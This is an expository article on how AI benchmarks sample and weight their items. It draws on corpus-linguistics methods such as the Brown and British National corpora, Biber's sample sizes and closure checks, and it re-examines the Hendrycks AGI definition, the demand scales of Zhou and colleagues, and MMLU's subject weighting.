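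Requiring the machine to be natural, in the sense that it needs only a short program to translate to and from some standard machine, just moves the choice to the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes. Legg and Veness accept that bad machines exist and offer some evidence that ordinary ones are safe. Their results were much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of its outputs. These were small changes to a single language, however, so it is unclear whether a very different language would rank the agents in the same order.

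They also suggest a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would come up in the test about as often as in life. Building one would require knowing how often each challenge comes up in life, and the weights are already hard to choose because that information is missing.

### Ten human abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. For the range, it uses the categories of ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of test and working out which results rise and fall together.

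The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of items, so a tester may use 500 mathematics questions and 50 memory questions without changing either ability's weight.

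*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that fixing the list in advance prevents a system from passing by excelling on a favourable subset. The paper also distinguishes the origin of the theory, which had nothing to do with AI, from the later choice of weights. Evidence that human abilities fall into these groups doesn't show that each group should count for a tenth of the score.

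The effect of equal weighting also depends on how abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities back to a list of 16 by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped physical and sensory abilities such as smell and touch. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which gives long-term memory 20% of the total. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57% on their test. If they had merged the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% with the same answers.

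Similar choices arise within each ability. For example, knowledge of history is worth 2% of the total score, and reacting quickly to a single signal is worth 1%.

### When an average hides a missing ability

GPT-5 reached 57% despite scoring zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that very different failures count the same under equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets nine points from the two combined, as does a system with those scores reversed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent.

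The objection is partly to the weights and partly to averaging itself, because in any weighted average, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure based on coherence instead. Two simpler alternatives are to report the lowest of the ten results or their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product). The table compares these methods for four invented systems.

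| Results on ten abilities | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% on all ten | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 90% on nine, 0% on one | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% on nine, 1% on one | 81.1% | 57% | 1% |
| 90% on nine, 10% on one | 82% | 72% | 10% |

Unlike the average, the geometric mean separates the first two systems, but it is extremely sensitive near zero. If the test has 100 items for the weak ability, a single lucky pass moves the total from 0% to 57%. Using the lowest result as the total is steadier but leaves out everything a system does well. Both methods need plenty of items for every ability, since any of the ten could decide the score. A poorly measured ability can shift an ordinary average by at most ten points.

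### Items described by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also draw on psychology, but they keep only abilities they think make sense for machines. They consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI systems, whereas the Hendrycks test bases a fifth of its score on these two abilities.

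Their method labels the items before anyone looks at a system's results. It rates each item on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above for a very high one. Each step up a scale is meant to correspond to roughly a tenfold drop in the share of people who could solve the item. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Ten easy sums, for example, take longer than one and offer more chances to slip, but they demand no more skill with numbers.

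Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks demanded of different abilities, and its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers on a sample. Most of the items did not require any understanding of other minds or any spatial reasoning. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also relied considerably on most of the other abilities. Labels such as "reasoning" are therefore a poor guide to balance. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

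To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues select the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot the system's pass rate at each level of that demand, fit a falling curve, and define the system's ability as the level at which it passes half the items. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this gave Meta's Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3. Its average score on the roughly 3,800 items was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower the average to below 40% but would not change the pass rate at each level or the measured ability.

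The share of items at each level strongly affects an average score, but it hardly matters for an ability estimate once each level has enough items to give a reliable pass rate. When Zhou and colleagues thinned out clusters of items with similar demands, the remaining 6,179 items produced nearly the same ability profiles as the full set.

They also tested whether the scales help predict success on tasks outside the set. For each of 15 models, they trained a program to predict the model's success on an item from the item's demand levels and how easy it was to guess, then tested the program on benchmarks left out of the training. Given one item that the model passed and one that it failed, the program assigned the passed item a higher chance of success about 75% of the time. A language model trained on the text of the questions reached 69%, and guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence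 for the categories than their origin in psychology, although all 20 benchmarks were question-and-answer tests of the kind that AI researchers publish.

Zhou and colleagues had few items at level 5, the top of their scales, and the best models still passed many of them. The curves for those models therefore depend on the assumption that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and testing stronger models will require harder items. Covering every combination of levels would take about 600 trillion items, so the study examines one scale at a time. It also reports 18 separate abilities, so anyone who wants a single number for general ability still has to choose how to weight them.

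### Whether any finite set can stand for general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, think it is a mistake to try to measure general ability with a benchmark. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its rooms have arbitrary themes, such as carrots or tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that a benchmark similarly cannot cover all of "language understanding" or "visual understanding", even if more tasks are added, because any dataset is finite and reflects the setting in which people made it.

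Raji and colleagues draw their evidence from two influential benchmarks. GLUE tests language understanding. Its creators gathered about 30 task suggestions from colleagues and kept about nine, largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Its creators described its coverage of the visual world as the most comprehensive available, but an analysis of the 2011 version found that 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience".

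The criticism of these benchmarks is convincing, but the argument that they fail because they are finite is weaker. A sample does not have to contain everything it represents. These benchmarks fall short because nobody drew their tasks at random from a list of everything they are meant to cover, and making them larger would not change that.

Legg and Hutter defined a population of tasks for general ability, and Legg and Veness sampled from it. But there are many possible definitions and no agreed way to choose between them. Raji and colleagues also say that a serious test of general ability would select its tasks systematically or from a theory of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues have since done this, which answers the complaint that task categories are arbitrary but doesn't settle how large each category should be.

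*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that builds and analyses benchmarks, reports that models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects that appear unrelated. Epoch AI gives two possible explanations. One is that a single underlying ability drives all the scores. If so, almost any broad mixture of tasks will rank models in much the same order, and the choice of tasks may matter less than it seems. The other is that companies work separately on many subjects before each release. In that case the correlation could fail to hold on tasks that no company has worked on, which are the tasks that existing benchmarks are most likely to lack.

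### Benchmarks that answer a specific question

Raji and colleagues recommend that benchmarks test concrete tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they suggest methods such as systematic test suites, audits and error analysis. Epoch AI also starts much of its work from broad questions, but it designs a separate benchmark for each. For example, it has models play a long strategy board game repeatedly to test whether AI can learn during use. As of August 2026, the models had shown little or no improvement with practice.

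This result is interesting regardless of what share of human activity consists of board games. The benchmark works more like a laboratory experiment than a survey. Its designers look for a task that would show learning clearly, and a representative mixture of tasks might only make the learning harder to detect.

How much such a benchmark needs a defined population of tasks depends on the question. If the question is whether AI can ever produce a new mathematical idea, one good example is enough to show that it can, and Epoch AI selects unsolved problems that seem likely to require a new idea. A failure is harder to interpret. Models that don't improve at one board game may still learn from practice at other things, so a general conclusion would require more games and some tasks that aren't games. Another of Epoch AI's questions, "Can AI do my job?", is about all the tasks in a job, so a test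 that left out half of them could not answer it.

### Why a narrow task avoids most of the dispute

*AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes testing tasks from testing abilities. An evaluator can specify a task and use it as a measuring instrument, whereas an ability is a theoretical idea inferred from performance on tasks. When the target is an ability, there is no clear definition of which tasks to use.

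The insurer tests the task of deciding claims, which may involve reading, arithmetic and guessing at the claimant's motives. It doesn't have to work out how much of each the task involves, or whether psychologists would divide these abilities differently, because a random sample of claims calls for them in whatever proportions the work requires. It doesn't have to choose a reference machine either, because the claims database supplies the weights.

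The choice of score is still open to argument, because the insurer can weight all claims equally or weight each by the cost of a wrong decision. In the earlier example, the assistant decided 82% of all claims correctly but only 40% of liability claims. If a wrong decision on a liability claim costs ten times as much as one on any other claim, weighting by cost lowers the score from 82% to 69%. The insurer can check the tenfold figure in its own accounts and choose a score based on whether it cares more about the number of mistakes or their cost.

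## How linguists build general and specialised text collections

The insurer can take both its test items and their weights from its claims database, but a group that tests general reasoning has to find both for itself. Linguists have worked in both situations since the 1960s. They study language through a corpus (plural corpora), a collection of texts or transcripts that they treat as a sample. A linguist who wants to describe calls to a telephone operator is roughly in the insurer's position. One who wants to describe English is closer to the group testing general reasoning, because nobody has a list of everything that people say and write in English.

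### The Brown corpus

In the *Brown Corpus Manual*, Francis and Kucera (1964) describe an early computer corpus of about a million words of American English. Their target population was edited prose printed in the United States in 1961. They left out verse, drama and any fiction that was more than half dialogue.

Their sampling frame for most of the corpus was the holdings of the Brown University Library and the Providence Athenaeum, both in Providence, Rhode Island. They chose newspapers mainly from a list of those the New York Public Library kept on microfilm, and some of the hobby magazines from a large second-hand shop in New York. The frame was narrower than the population because it left out any book that neither library held.

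Francis and Kucera divided the population into 15 categories and took 500 samples of about 2,000 words each. The six people at a conference in February 1963 each wrote down how many samples every category should have. Francis and Kucera averaged the answers to set the category sizes, then changed a few as the work went on. Learned writing got 80 samples, press reports got 44 and science fiction got six. Within each category they mostly used a table of random numbers to pick the publication and the page to start from.

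The result is a stratified random sample in which a panel of six people chose the weight of each category. The random draw prevented favouritism within a category, but the 16% share for learned writing was the panel's judgement, and six other people might well have given it 10%.

### The British National Corpus

The British National Corpus, which dates from the early 1990s, is about a hundred times larger. According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, it has about 100 million words, 90% written and 10% spoken. Its builders agreed that a general corpus would ideally contain a high proportion of speech, but recording and transcribing conversation costs far more than acquiring printed text, and this largely explains the split. Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, considers most general corpora badly balanced for this reason, and mentions estimates from 50% to 90% for the best share of speech.

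The written part breaks down by subject as follows.

| Subject | Share of written words |
|---|---|
| World affairs | 19.6% |
| Imaginative (literary and creative works) | 18.8% |
| Social science | 15.9% |
| Leisure | 13.9% |
| Commerce and finance | 8.3% |
| Applied science | 8.2% |
| Arts | 7.5% |
| Natural and pure science | 4.3% |
| Belief and thought | 3.5% |

The builders had aimed for 25% imaginative writing. Catalogues suggested that its share of published output was well below that, but the builders wanted to reflect literature's cultural influence. They set the targets for the other eight subjects by consensus, loosely following the pattern of British book publishing, and set separate targets for medium (books, periodicals and so on) and for date. They set no targets for combinations of subject and medium, such as science periodicals, so a corpus could meet every target and still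 have an odd mixture of the two.

The builders also had to decide whose language they were sampling. A corpus can reflect what people write and say (production) or what they read and hear (reception). The two differ greatly because few people write for publication but many read their work. The builders tried to allow for both. For reception, they consulted bestseller lists, literary prizes and library loans. For everyday speech, according to the British National Corpus' *Creating the BNC*, a market research firm recruited 124 volunteers of different ages and social groups across the UK, who recorded their own conversations for two or three days.

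The builders picked half of the books at random from a 1992 catalogue of books in print, regardless of subject. They classified these books only afterwards and used them as a control group to check the categories they had used to choose the other half. Someone assembling a reasoning test could do the same by drawing some items at random from the sources and checking how far their mix differs from the planned one.

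### Why not sample in strict proportion?

The insurer got its best estimate of overall accuracy from a sample drawn in proportion to last year's claims. The builders of the British National Corpus rejected the equivalent method of choosing books in proportion to their sales. A few titles sell in huge numbers and most sell modestly, so this method would have given the corpus a very narrow range of writing.

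*Representativeness in corpus design* (Biber, 1993) defines representativeness as the extent to which a sample includes "the full range of variability in a population". Biber roughly estimates that a corpus sampled in proportion to everything people say and write would be about 90% conversation. Its averages would be right for the language as a whole, but it would contain very little legal writing or news reporting, and linguists usually want to know how the varieties of a language differ.

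This definition is closer to what evaluators would call coverage. It differs from proportional sampling less than it seems to, because the disagreement is over whether to report a profile or a single average, as in the help-desk assistant example. Weighting the categories could still recover the average if someone knew each category's share of the language, but for English, people can only guess those shares.

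Biber also calculated how many texts a corpus needs. The formula is the one for a pass rate, except that *s*, the standard deviation of a feature's rate from text to text, replaces √(*p*(1 − *p*)). With *e* as the acceptable error in the average,

*n* = (1.96 × *s*/*e*)²

In Biber's data, nouns occurred about 180.5 times per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 35.6. Estimating that rate to within 5% takes about 60 texts. Conditional clauses occurred only 2.5 times per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and estimating their rate with the same relative precision takes about 1,190 texts. More texts are needed because conditional clauses are common in some texts and almost absent from others, whereas most texts use nouns at a similar rate. The Brown corpus, with 500 samples, is therefore large enough to estimate the noun rate this precisely but too small to do the same for conditional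 clauses.

Nobody knows these standard deviations before collecting some texts, so Biber proposes working in cycles. The linguist first uses theory to list the kinds of text that exist and the features to study, then collects a small pilot corpus. The linguist uses the pilot to find which categories vary most and revises the design before collecting more texts.

### Outside and inside criteria

Linguists can select texts by external criteria, which are facts about a text's origin and use, such as who published it, when, and for what readers. Internal criteria concern the language in the text, such as its vocabulary or how formal its sentences are. Sinclair insists on external criteria alone, and warns of a "vicious circle" if people who analyse a corpus build it to match what they already believe about the language. For example, someone who fills a corpus with texts known to be rich in proper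 nouns cannot use it to discover that proper nouns are common.

Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992), in *Corpus design criteria*, see problems with using only internal or only external criteria to select texts. Selecting texts only by their language would yield no information about how language depends on its setting. But a corpus based only on external categories, such as "newspaper" or "textbook", may miss important variation within a category. They would start from external criteria and examine the language afterwards, which fits Biber's cycle. The analysis can lead a linguist to split a category in two or draw more texts from it, as long as the linguist still chooses individual texts without regard to their language.

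Using more criteria also requires a larger corpus. In Sinclair's illustration, each criterion divides the texts into two groups, so four criteria produce 16 combinations. If every combination needs a million words, the corpus needs at least 16 million. Likewise, a test that splits items two ways by subject, length, language and format needs 800 items to have 50 per combination. A fifth two-way criterion would double that to 1,600.

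### Closure in specialised corpora

McEnery, Xiao and Tono (2006), in *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, set different standards for general and specialised corpora. They judge a general corpus mainly by the range and balance of its text types. A specialised corpus can also be measured for closure, which means testing whether adding more text still brings in anything new. They expect some range from a specialised corpus too. For example, a corpus of calls to an operator should include reports of faulty lines, requests for an engineer and number checks, from a variety of callers and operators.

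To measure closure of vocabulary, linguists divide a corpus into segments with equal numbers of words. They list every different word in the first segment, then add the new words from each later segment in turn. A graph of the list's length against the number of segments rises steeply at first. If it flattens out, the vocabulary has reached closure.

Closure requires the number of new words per segment to fall close to zero. McEnery and colleagues also describe it as the point where each new segment adds about as many new words as the one before, but this is too loose, because a list that gains 100 words with every segment fits that description and never levels off.

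Sinclair compares two corpora of a million words each. One is the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus, a British counterpart of Brown, and the other contains only the English of computer science.

| | General | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Different word forms | 69,990 | 27,210 |
| Forms that occur once | 36,796 | 11,430 |
| Forms that occur 200 times or more | 471 | 687 |

The forms that occur only once give a quick estimate of how far each corpus is from closure. In the general corpus, they make up 36,796 words in a million, or 3.7%. By the Good-Turing estimate, this is also about the chance that the next word from the same source will be new. For the computer science corpus the figure is 1.1%. Another 1,000 words would add roughly 37 new forms to the general corpus and 11 to the specialised one, which is much nearer to closure but hasn't reached it. These figures are rough because words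 are added in whole texts, and a text on a new topic can bring many new forms at once.

Two people can measure closure and get the same answer, which is not possible for balance. But linguists have mostly applied closure to vocabulary and seldom to grammar, so a corpus with a closed vocabulary may still be too small for studying sentences. Closure also depends entirely on the source, so a linguist who keeps adding articles from one newspaper's sports pages may approach it without learning anything about the rest of the paper.

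### Sixteen samples of Wikipedia

Linguists can rarely check a corpus against the whole population of texts it represents, but Wikipedia is an exception because anyone can download all of it. In *Exploring Methods for Evaluating Corpus Representativeness*, Gray, Egbert and Biber describe an experiment on about 5.3 million Wikipedia articles with 2.4 billion words. They drew sixteen corpora from these articles, one for each combination of four sampling methods and four sizes. The methods were simple random sampling, stratified random sampling, convenience sampling and quota sampling, which fills a target for each category without a random draw. The corpora ranged from about 53 to about 53,000 articles.

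They planned to measure how often certain features occurred per 1,000 words in each corpus and in the whole of Wikipedia. The features included very common words such as "the", ordinary ones such as "computer", technical ones such as "metastasize", and both common and rare points of grammar. A corpus represents Wikipedia well for a given feature if the mean and standard deviation of that feature's frequency are close to those for the whole of Wikipedia.

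In the Wikipedia experiments reported in *The Influence of Domain and Distribution Considerations on Corpus Representativeness*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) found that good sampling methods and large samples overcame selection bias but not coverage bias. Selection bias arises when the sample differs from the texts available to choose from, and coverage bias arises when those available texts differ from the population the researcher wants to describe. The effect of coverage bias on accuracy was unpredictable.

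The insurer's database, which lacked liability claims, had the same fault. That error was easy to calculate because the invented example gave the share and pass rate of the missing claims. In practice, the evaluator knows neither figure and so cannot simply subtract the bias.

The 2022 experiments belong to a book in which Egbert and colleagues reorganise the subject around two questions: what a corpus should contain and how many texts it needs. *Corpus Representativeness* uses domain considerations to answer the first and distribution considerations to answer the second. *Domain Considerations* (2022) breaks the first question into three steps: describing the kind of language as fully as possible, specifying the texts that are available, and sampling from those. A corpus builder finds coverage bias by comparing the results of the first two steps.

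The number of texts a collection needs depends on the type of question. *Distribution Considerations* (2022) separates studies of how often a feature occurs from studies of how many different items exist. An estimated rate stabilises once the sample is large enough, and the builder can calculate the size required. A count of different words keeps growing as texts are added, so the chapter recommends larger collections for such studies. Similarly, a few hundred evaluation items may measure a system's pass rate quite well without revealing all the ways it can fail.

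Egbert and colleagues treat representativeness as a matter of degree that always depends on the research goal. A corpus may be good enough for studying common grammar but useless for studying rare words. On this view, it makes little sense to call a corpus or a benchmark representative without naming the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

### Is balance an act of faith?

McEnery and colleagues write that any claim of balance in a general corpus is largely "an act of faith", because no reliable measure of balance exists and builders rely on intuition and best estimates. Many builders copy an established design. The American, Korean and Polish national corpora all followed the British one, on the assumption that they would then be balanced too. Sinclair goes further and says that the parts of an unlimited population have no correct proportions.

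Atkins, Clear and Ostler accept that nobody can prove a corpus is balanced, but they think it would be short-sighted to put off using corpora until someone can balance one scientifically, and hasty to dismiss findings for lack of that proof. They advise users to keep asking whether a particular bias could have produced a particular result.

In Sinclair's own work, an early corpus for learners' dictionaries and grammars contained a lot of literary fiction because a sponsor thought that "good writing" would reassure users. When the team began work on a grammar, they found that verbs such as "wail", "bark" and "grin" introduced speech too often, a use that is common in novels but not much use to a beginner. The team could trace the problem to the fiction and roughly correct for it because the builders had documented what they included and why.

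Published articles often give too little information to judge how a corpus was built. Hashimoto and Nelson, in *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting*, examined 709 uses of corpora in articles from three specialist journals between 2010 and 2019. In 57.7% of cases the article did not report how the texts were sampled, and in 14.5% it did not describe the population at all. For 307 of the 440 corpora that earlier studies had already used, the article did not refer to any further documentation, such as the manual to which an article on a well-known corpus might reasonably leave these details.

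Egbert and colleagues also surveyed 30 major corpora and found no sign that anyone had tested any of them for representativeness. Davies (2023) disputes this in *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, a hostile review of their book. Davies built several of the corpora they criticise, so is hardly neutral, but makes a serious argument that researchers validate a corpus whenever they compare its results with those of other corpora and methods. If a corpus shows that the word "banjaxed" is more common in Ireland than elsewhere, and separate studies of Irish English agree, the agreement counts in the corpus's favour.

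Agreement between corpora does count, at least for the features that people have compared, but it can't expose a gap that all the corpora share. Davies gives an example of a long-lasting gap. The written part of the British National Corpus contained nothing from the web until its successor came out in 2021. *The Written British National Corpus 2014* (Brezina, Hawtin and McEnery, 2021) describes that successor, which also has 100 million words and a comparable design. For more than two decades, anyone who used the original to describe current English was missing a growing part of what people read.

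### Choosing test items without looking at the scores

The rule about external criteria applies almost unchanged to AI evaluation. The internal feature of a test item is whether systems pass it, and a builder who selects items by that feature partly decides the result in advance.

Suppose two assistants each decide 82% of claims correctly and their errors are unrelated. An insurer runs the first on 200 random claims and keeps only the 36 it gets wrong as a "hard" test. The first assistant scores zero on this test if it repeats its answers. The second scores about 82%, although it is no better at deciding claims. The errors of real systems overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but the first assistant would still look worse because the insurer used its mistakes to pick the items.

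External criteria for claims include the type of claim, the amount, the date and whether the file contains handwriting. The insurer can record all of these before running any system. It can also follow Biber's cycle. If a pilot shows that results on liability claims vary a great deal, it can draw more liability claims, at random, and weight them accordingly. Here the scores influence how many items a stratum gets and have no say in which items those are. (Researchers also use scores to shorten an existing set, but then they have the full set to check the short one against.)

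### A closure check for the claims test

Closure is harder to apply to a test because a test has no vocabulary to count. The insurer can count types of mistake instead. It draws claims at random in batches of 100, runs the assistant on them, and has a claims specialist label each failure by type, such as "misread the date of the policy" or "missed an exclusion". After each batch, it counts the types that had not appeared before. The figures here are invented.

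| Claims so far | Failures in batch | New types in batch | Types so far | Types seen only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 200 | 17 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| 300 | 19 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 400 | 18 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

The number of new types falls from nine to one, and the curve seems to flatten after the third batch, but the last column is a better guide. After 200 claims, five types had appeared only once, so the chance that the next claim would produce a new type of failure was about 5/200, or 2.5%. Since about 18% of claims fail, roughly one failure in seven would have been new. After 400 claims, the chance was about 2/400, or 0.5%, which is about one failure in 36.

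Stopping there is probably fine if the list is meant to help decide what to fix first, but not if it is meant to guarantee that no other type of failure exists. At 0.5%, an insurer with 40,000 claims a year could have up to 200 failures a year of kinds it has never seen.

The check works only if the claims arrive in random order. If all the motor claims came first, the curve would flatten and then jump when the home claims began. The specialist also has to decide how narrow the failure types should be before starting. A broad type such as "misread the file" would reach closure in one batch, while a separate type for every misread field might never reach it. The list applies only to the current version of the assistant, because a new version may fail in new ways. For a check that also works for later versions, the insurer can instead count new kinds of claim situation, whether or not the assistant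 handles them correctly.

Nothing similar is available for the reasoning test. The research group could add batches from its usual sources until no new failure types appeared, but this would establish closure only for those sources, as with the sports pages.

### Where test items differ from texts

Some of the linguists' sample sizes do not transfer to benchmarks. McEnery and colleagues cite Biber's finding that ten samples of 2,000 words are typically enough for one category of text. Ten items per subject would be too few for a benchmark, because a test item gives only one pass or fail, whereas a 2,000-word sample contains hundreds of nouns and so gives a fairly good estimate of a rate by itself. With ten items and a pass rate around 80%, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Sinclair warns that a part of a corpus that is adequate within the whole may be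 inadequate by itself, and this applies even more to a benchmark's subject scores.

Unlike texts in which a linguist counts nouns, test items also have a level of difficulty. Two tests can cover the same subjects in the same proportions, yet one system can score 90% on the first and 40% on the second because the second has harder questions. Matching subjects, sources and formats does not control for this. The insurer gets a suitable level of difficulty without trying, since a random draw includes hard claims about as often as its staff meet them. The research group has to choose a level. To avoid circularity, it needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the scores of the systems it will compare, such as the time a competent person takes or the demand ratings that Zhou and colleagues developed.

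The largest difference between corpora and AI benchmarks is that AI developers train their systems towards the test. Hashimoto and Nelson worry about heavy reuse of the British National Corpus, which accounted for at least 67 of the 709 uses they examined, because any flaw in it spreads through the research. But studying the corpus does not change British English, whereas training on benchmark items, or on close imitations, changes the system being measured. Its score can then rise much more than its performance on the wider population of tasks.

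This complicates Sinclair's advice to let users inspect both the contents of a corpus and the reasons for choosing them. A benchmark builder can keep the items private and publish the population, frame, strata, weights and sampling method, but developers can still see which kinds of task will count. This does no harm in the claims test, because the insurer wants an assistant that has practised on every kind of claim it receives. With a general benchmark, however, developers have a reason to concentrate on the published categories, and a system may improve at those without improving at tasks outside them.

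## What reviews and re-analyses of published benchmarks found

Linguists who checked articles about corpora found that many did not report how the texts were chosen. Bean and colleagues examined the same question, among others, in their review of 445 AI benchmarks.

The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language research, most of them held every year between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the abstracts and removed articles that did not mainly introduce a new benchmark for text or images. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 articles and kept 445.

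The team checked the automatic screening by sorting 50 of the 2,189 articles by hand. GPT-4o mini had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review. The Wilson interval for that proportion is about 57% to 98%, so the screening may have lost as few as 2% of the relevant articles or as many as 43%.

### How benchmark builders chose their items

One expert read each article and answered a fixed list of questions about the benchmark's aim, items, scoring and claims. The table below shows the answers on sampling. Its middle column adds up to more than 100% because many benchmarks combined methods.

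| Method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted (choosing items to fit a plan) | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion (keeping items that meet a rule) | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random, including stratified | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The convenience row has two figures because the article is inconsistent. Its results section reports 12.3% exclusive use and "another 27.0%" partial use, or 39.3% in total, but its recommendations give the total as 27.0%. Convenience sampling was more common than random sampling on either figure.

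Of the 445 benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 31.2% had items generated by a language model, and 47.5% were enlarged with synthetic examples. Adding such examples can make scores only slightly more precise, as with the questions generated from templates in GSM-Symbolic. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A larger convenience sample is not necessarily better. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition that bars calculators. Adding twenty more years of its exams would still give a test without hard arithmetic, because the problem writers all worked under the same rule. A benchmark builder could measure how much this matters by rewriting some problems with larger numbers and scoring the two versions separately.

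### What a review of papers cannot show

The figures on sampling are rough. Two experts independently coded 46 of the articles, and their answers on the sampling method overlapped by only 37.8% on average. Even when Bean and colleagues counted any overlap above 30% as agreement, the experts agreed on about 56% of articles, compared with the 50% that the study's formula assumes by chance. They agreed on 95% of articles about whether the benchmark was publicly available. Experts seem to have trouble telling from an article how its authors sampled, perhaps because the descriptions are vague.

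A review of articles also records what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team that drew its items at random but didn't say so would not appear in the random row. The review counts each article once, however widely its benchmark is used, and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Such a review also cannot measure how much sampling distorts scores. The scores of the 27% of benchmarks that rely partly on convenience sampling could be wrong by half a point or by twenty points. To measure the error, researchers have to examine the items in particular benchmarks and models' results on each one.

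### A general benchmark shaped by free questions

MMLU, the forerunner of MMLU-Pro, has been one of the most widely quoted tests of general knowledge. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) set out to cover "subjects that humans learn". Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources. These included practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for admissions.

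Every subject had to have at least 100 test questions, but the paper describes no target beyond that minimum. The supply of free questions also affected the classification. The "Other" category holds subjects that fit nowhere else and subjects without thousands of free questions, which is why the medical licensing questions are there and not in the sciences.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, re-analysed the results of 4,272 models on MMLU. They dropped the "miscellaneous" subject because its contents were too mixed, and after cleaning the data they had 13,232 items in 56 subjects. The subjects range from 91 to 1,534 items, with a median of 173. The table shows the weight of some subjects in two kinds of average.

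| Subject | Items | Weight if every item counts equally | Weight if every subject counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 11.6% | 1.8% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| A subject of median size | 173 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| College physics | 91 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Professional law has seventeen times the weight of college physics, though nobody chose that ratio. The size of "Moral scenarios" is equally accidental. It is large because Hendrycks and colleagues could take questions for it from ETHICS, a dataset they had made.

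### How the choice of average can reverse a ranking

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated MMLU accuracy over all the questions, while the public leaderboard that supplied the data for Xie and colleagues averaged the accuracies of the individual subjects. The same answers can therefore give a model two MMLU scores. The next table uses the real item counts and invented results for two models.

| | Professional law | Each of the other 55 subjects | Average over items | Average over subjects |
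|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 77.7% | 79.6% |
| Model B | 80% | 78% | 78.2% | 78.0% |

Model A does better than Model B in 55 of 56 subjects, but B has the higher average over items because law has so many items. A leads by 1.6 points in the average over subjects.

The second average is probably fairer for most purposes, because it removes the effect of how many free questions there were for each subject. But it still depends on how the students divided knowledge into subjects. Five of the 56 subjects are mathematics or statistics (elementary, high school and college mathematics, abstract algebra, and high school statistics), so together they have 8.9% of the weight. Law has three subjects and 5.4% of the weight. Literature, music and agriculture have no subject of their own. If the students had combined the five mathematics and statistics subjects into one, its weight would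 have been 1.9% with the same questions. The ten-ability test had the same problem with long-term memory.

The second average also makes each college physics question count about seventeen times as much as each law question. This adds little error to the overall score. For a model with 80% accuracy, 91 items give a margin of error of about eight points on college physics, which shrinks to 0.15 points when divided by 56 in the overall average. The physics score on its own still has the full eight-point margin.

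### How much the weights matter in practice

Real models' performance is seldom as uneven across subjects as that of A and B. Xie and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.916 between models' scores across all pairs of subjects. When models rank in nearly the same order on most subjects, reweighting the subjects cannot change the overall ranking much.

This is somewhat reassuring about MMLU, but the sample of models was itself unbalanced. About 98% were community variants, mostly built on a few base models, and their sizes ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Large models tend to beat small ones in every subject, which raises all the correlations. Among a few leading models of similar strength, scores in different subjects might be much less correlated.

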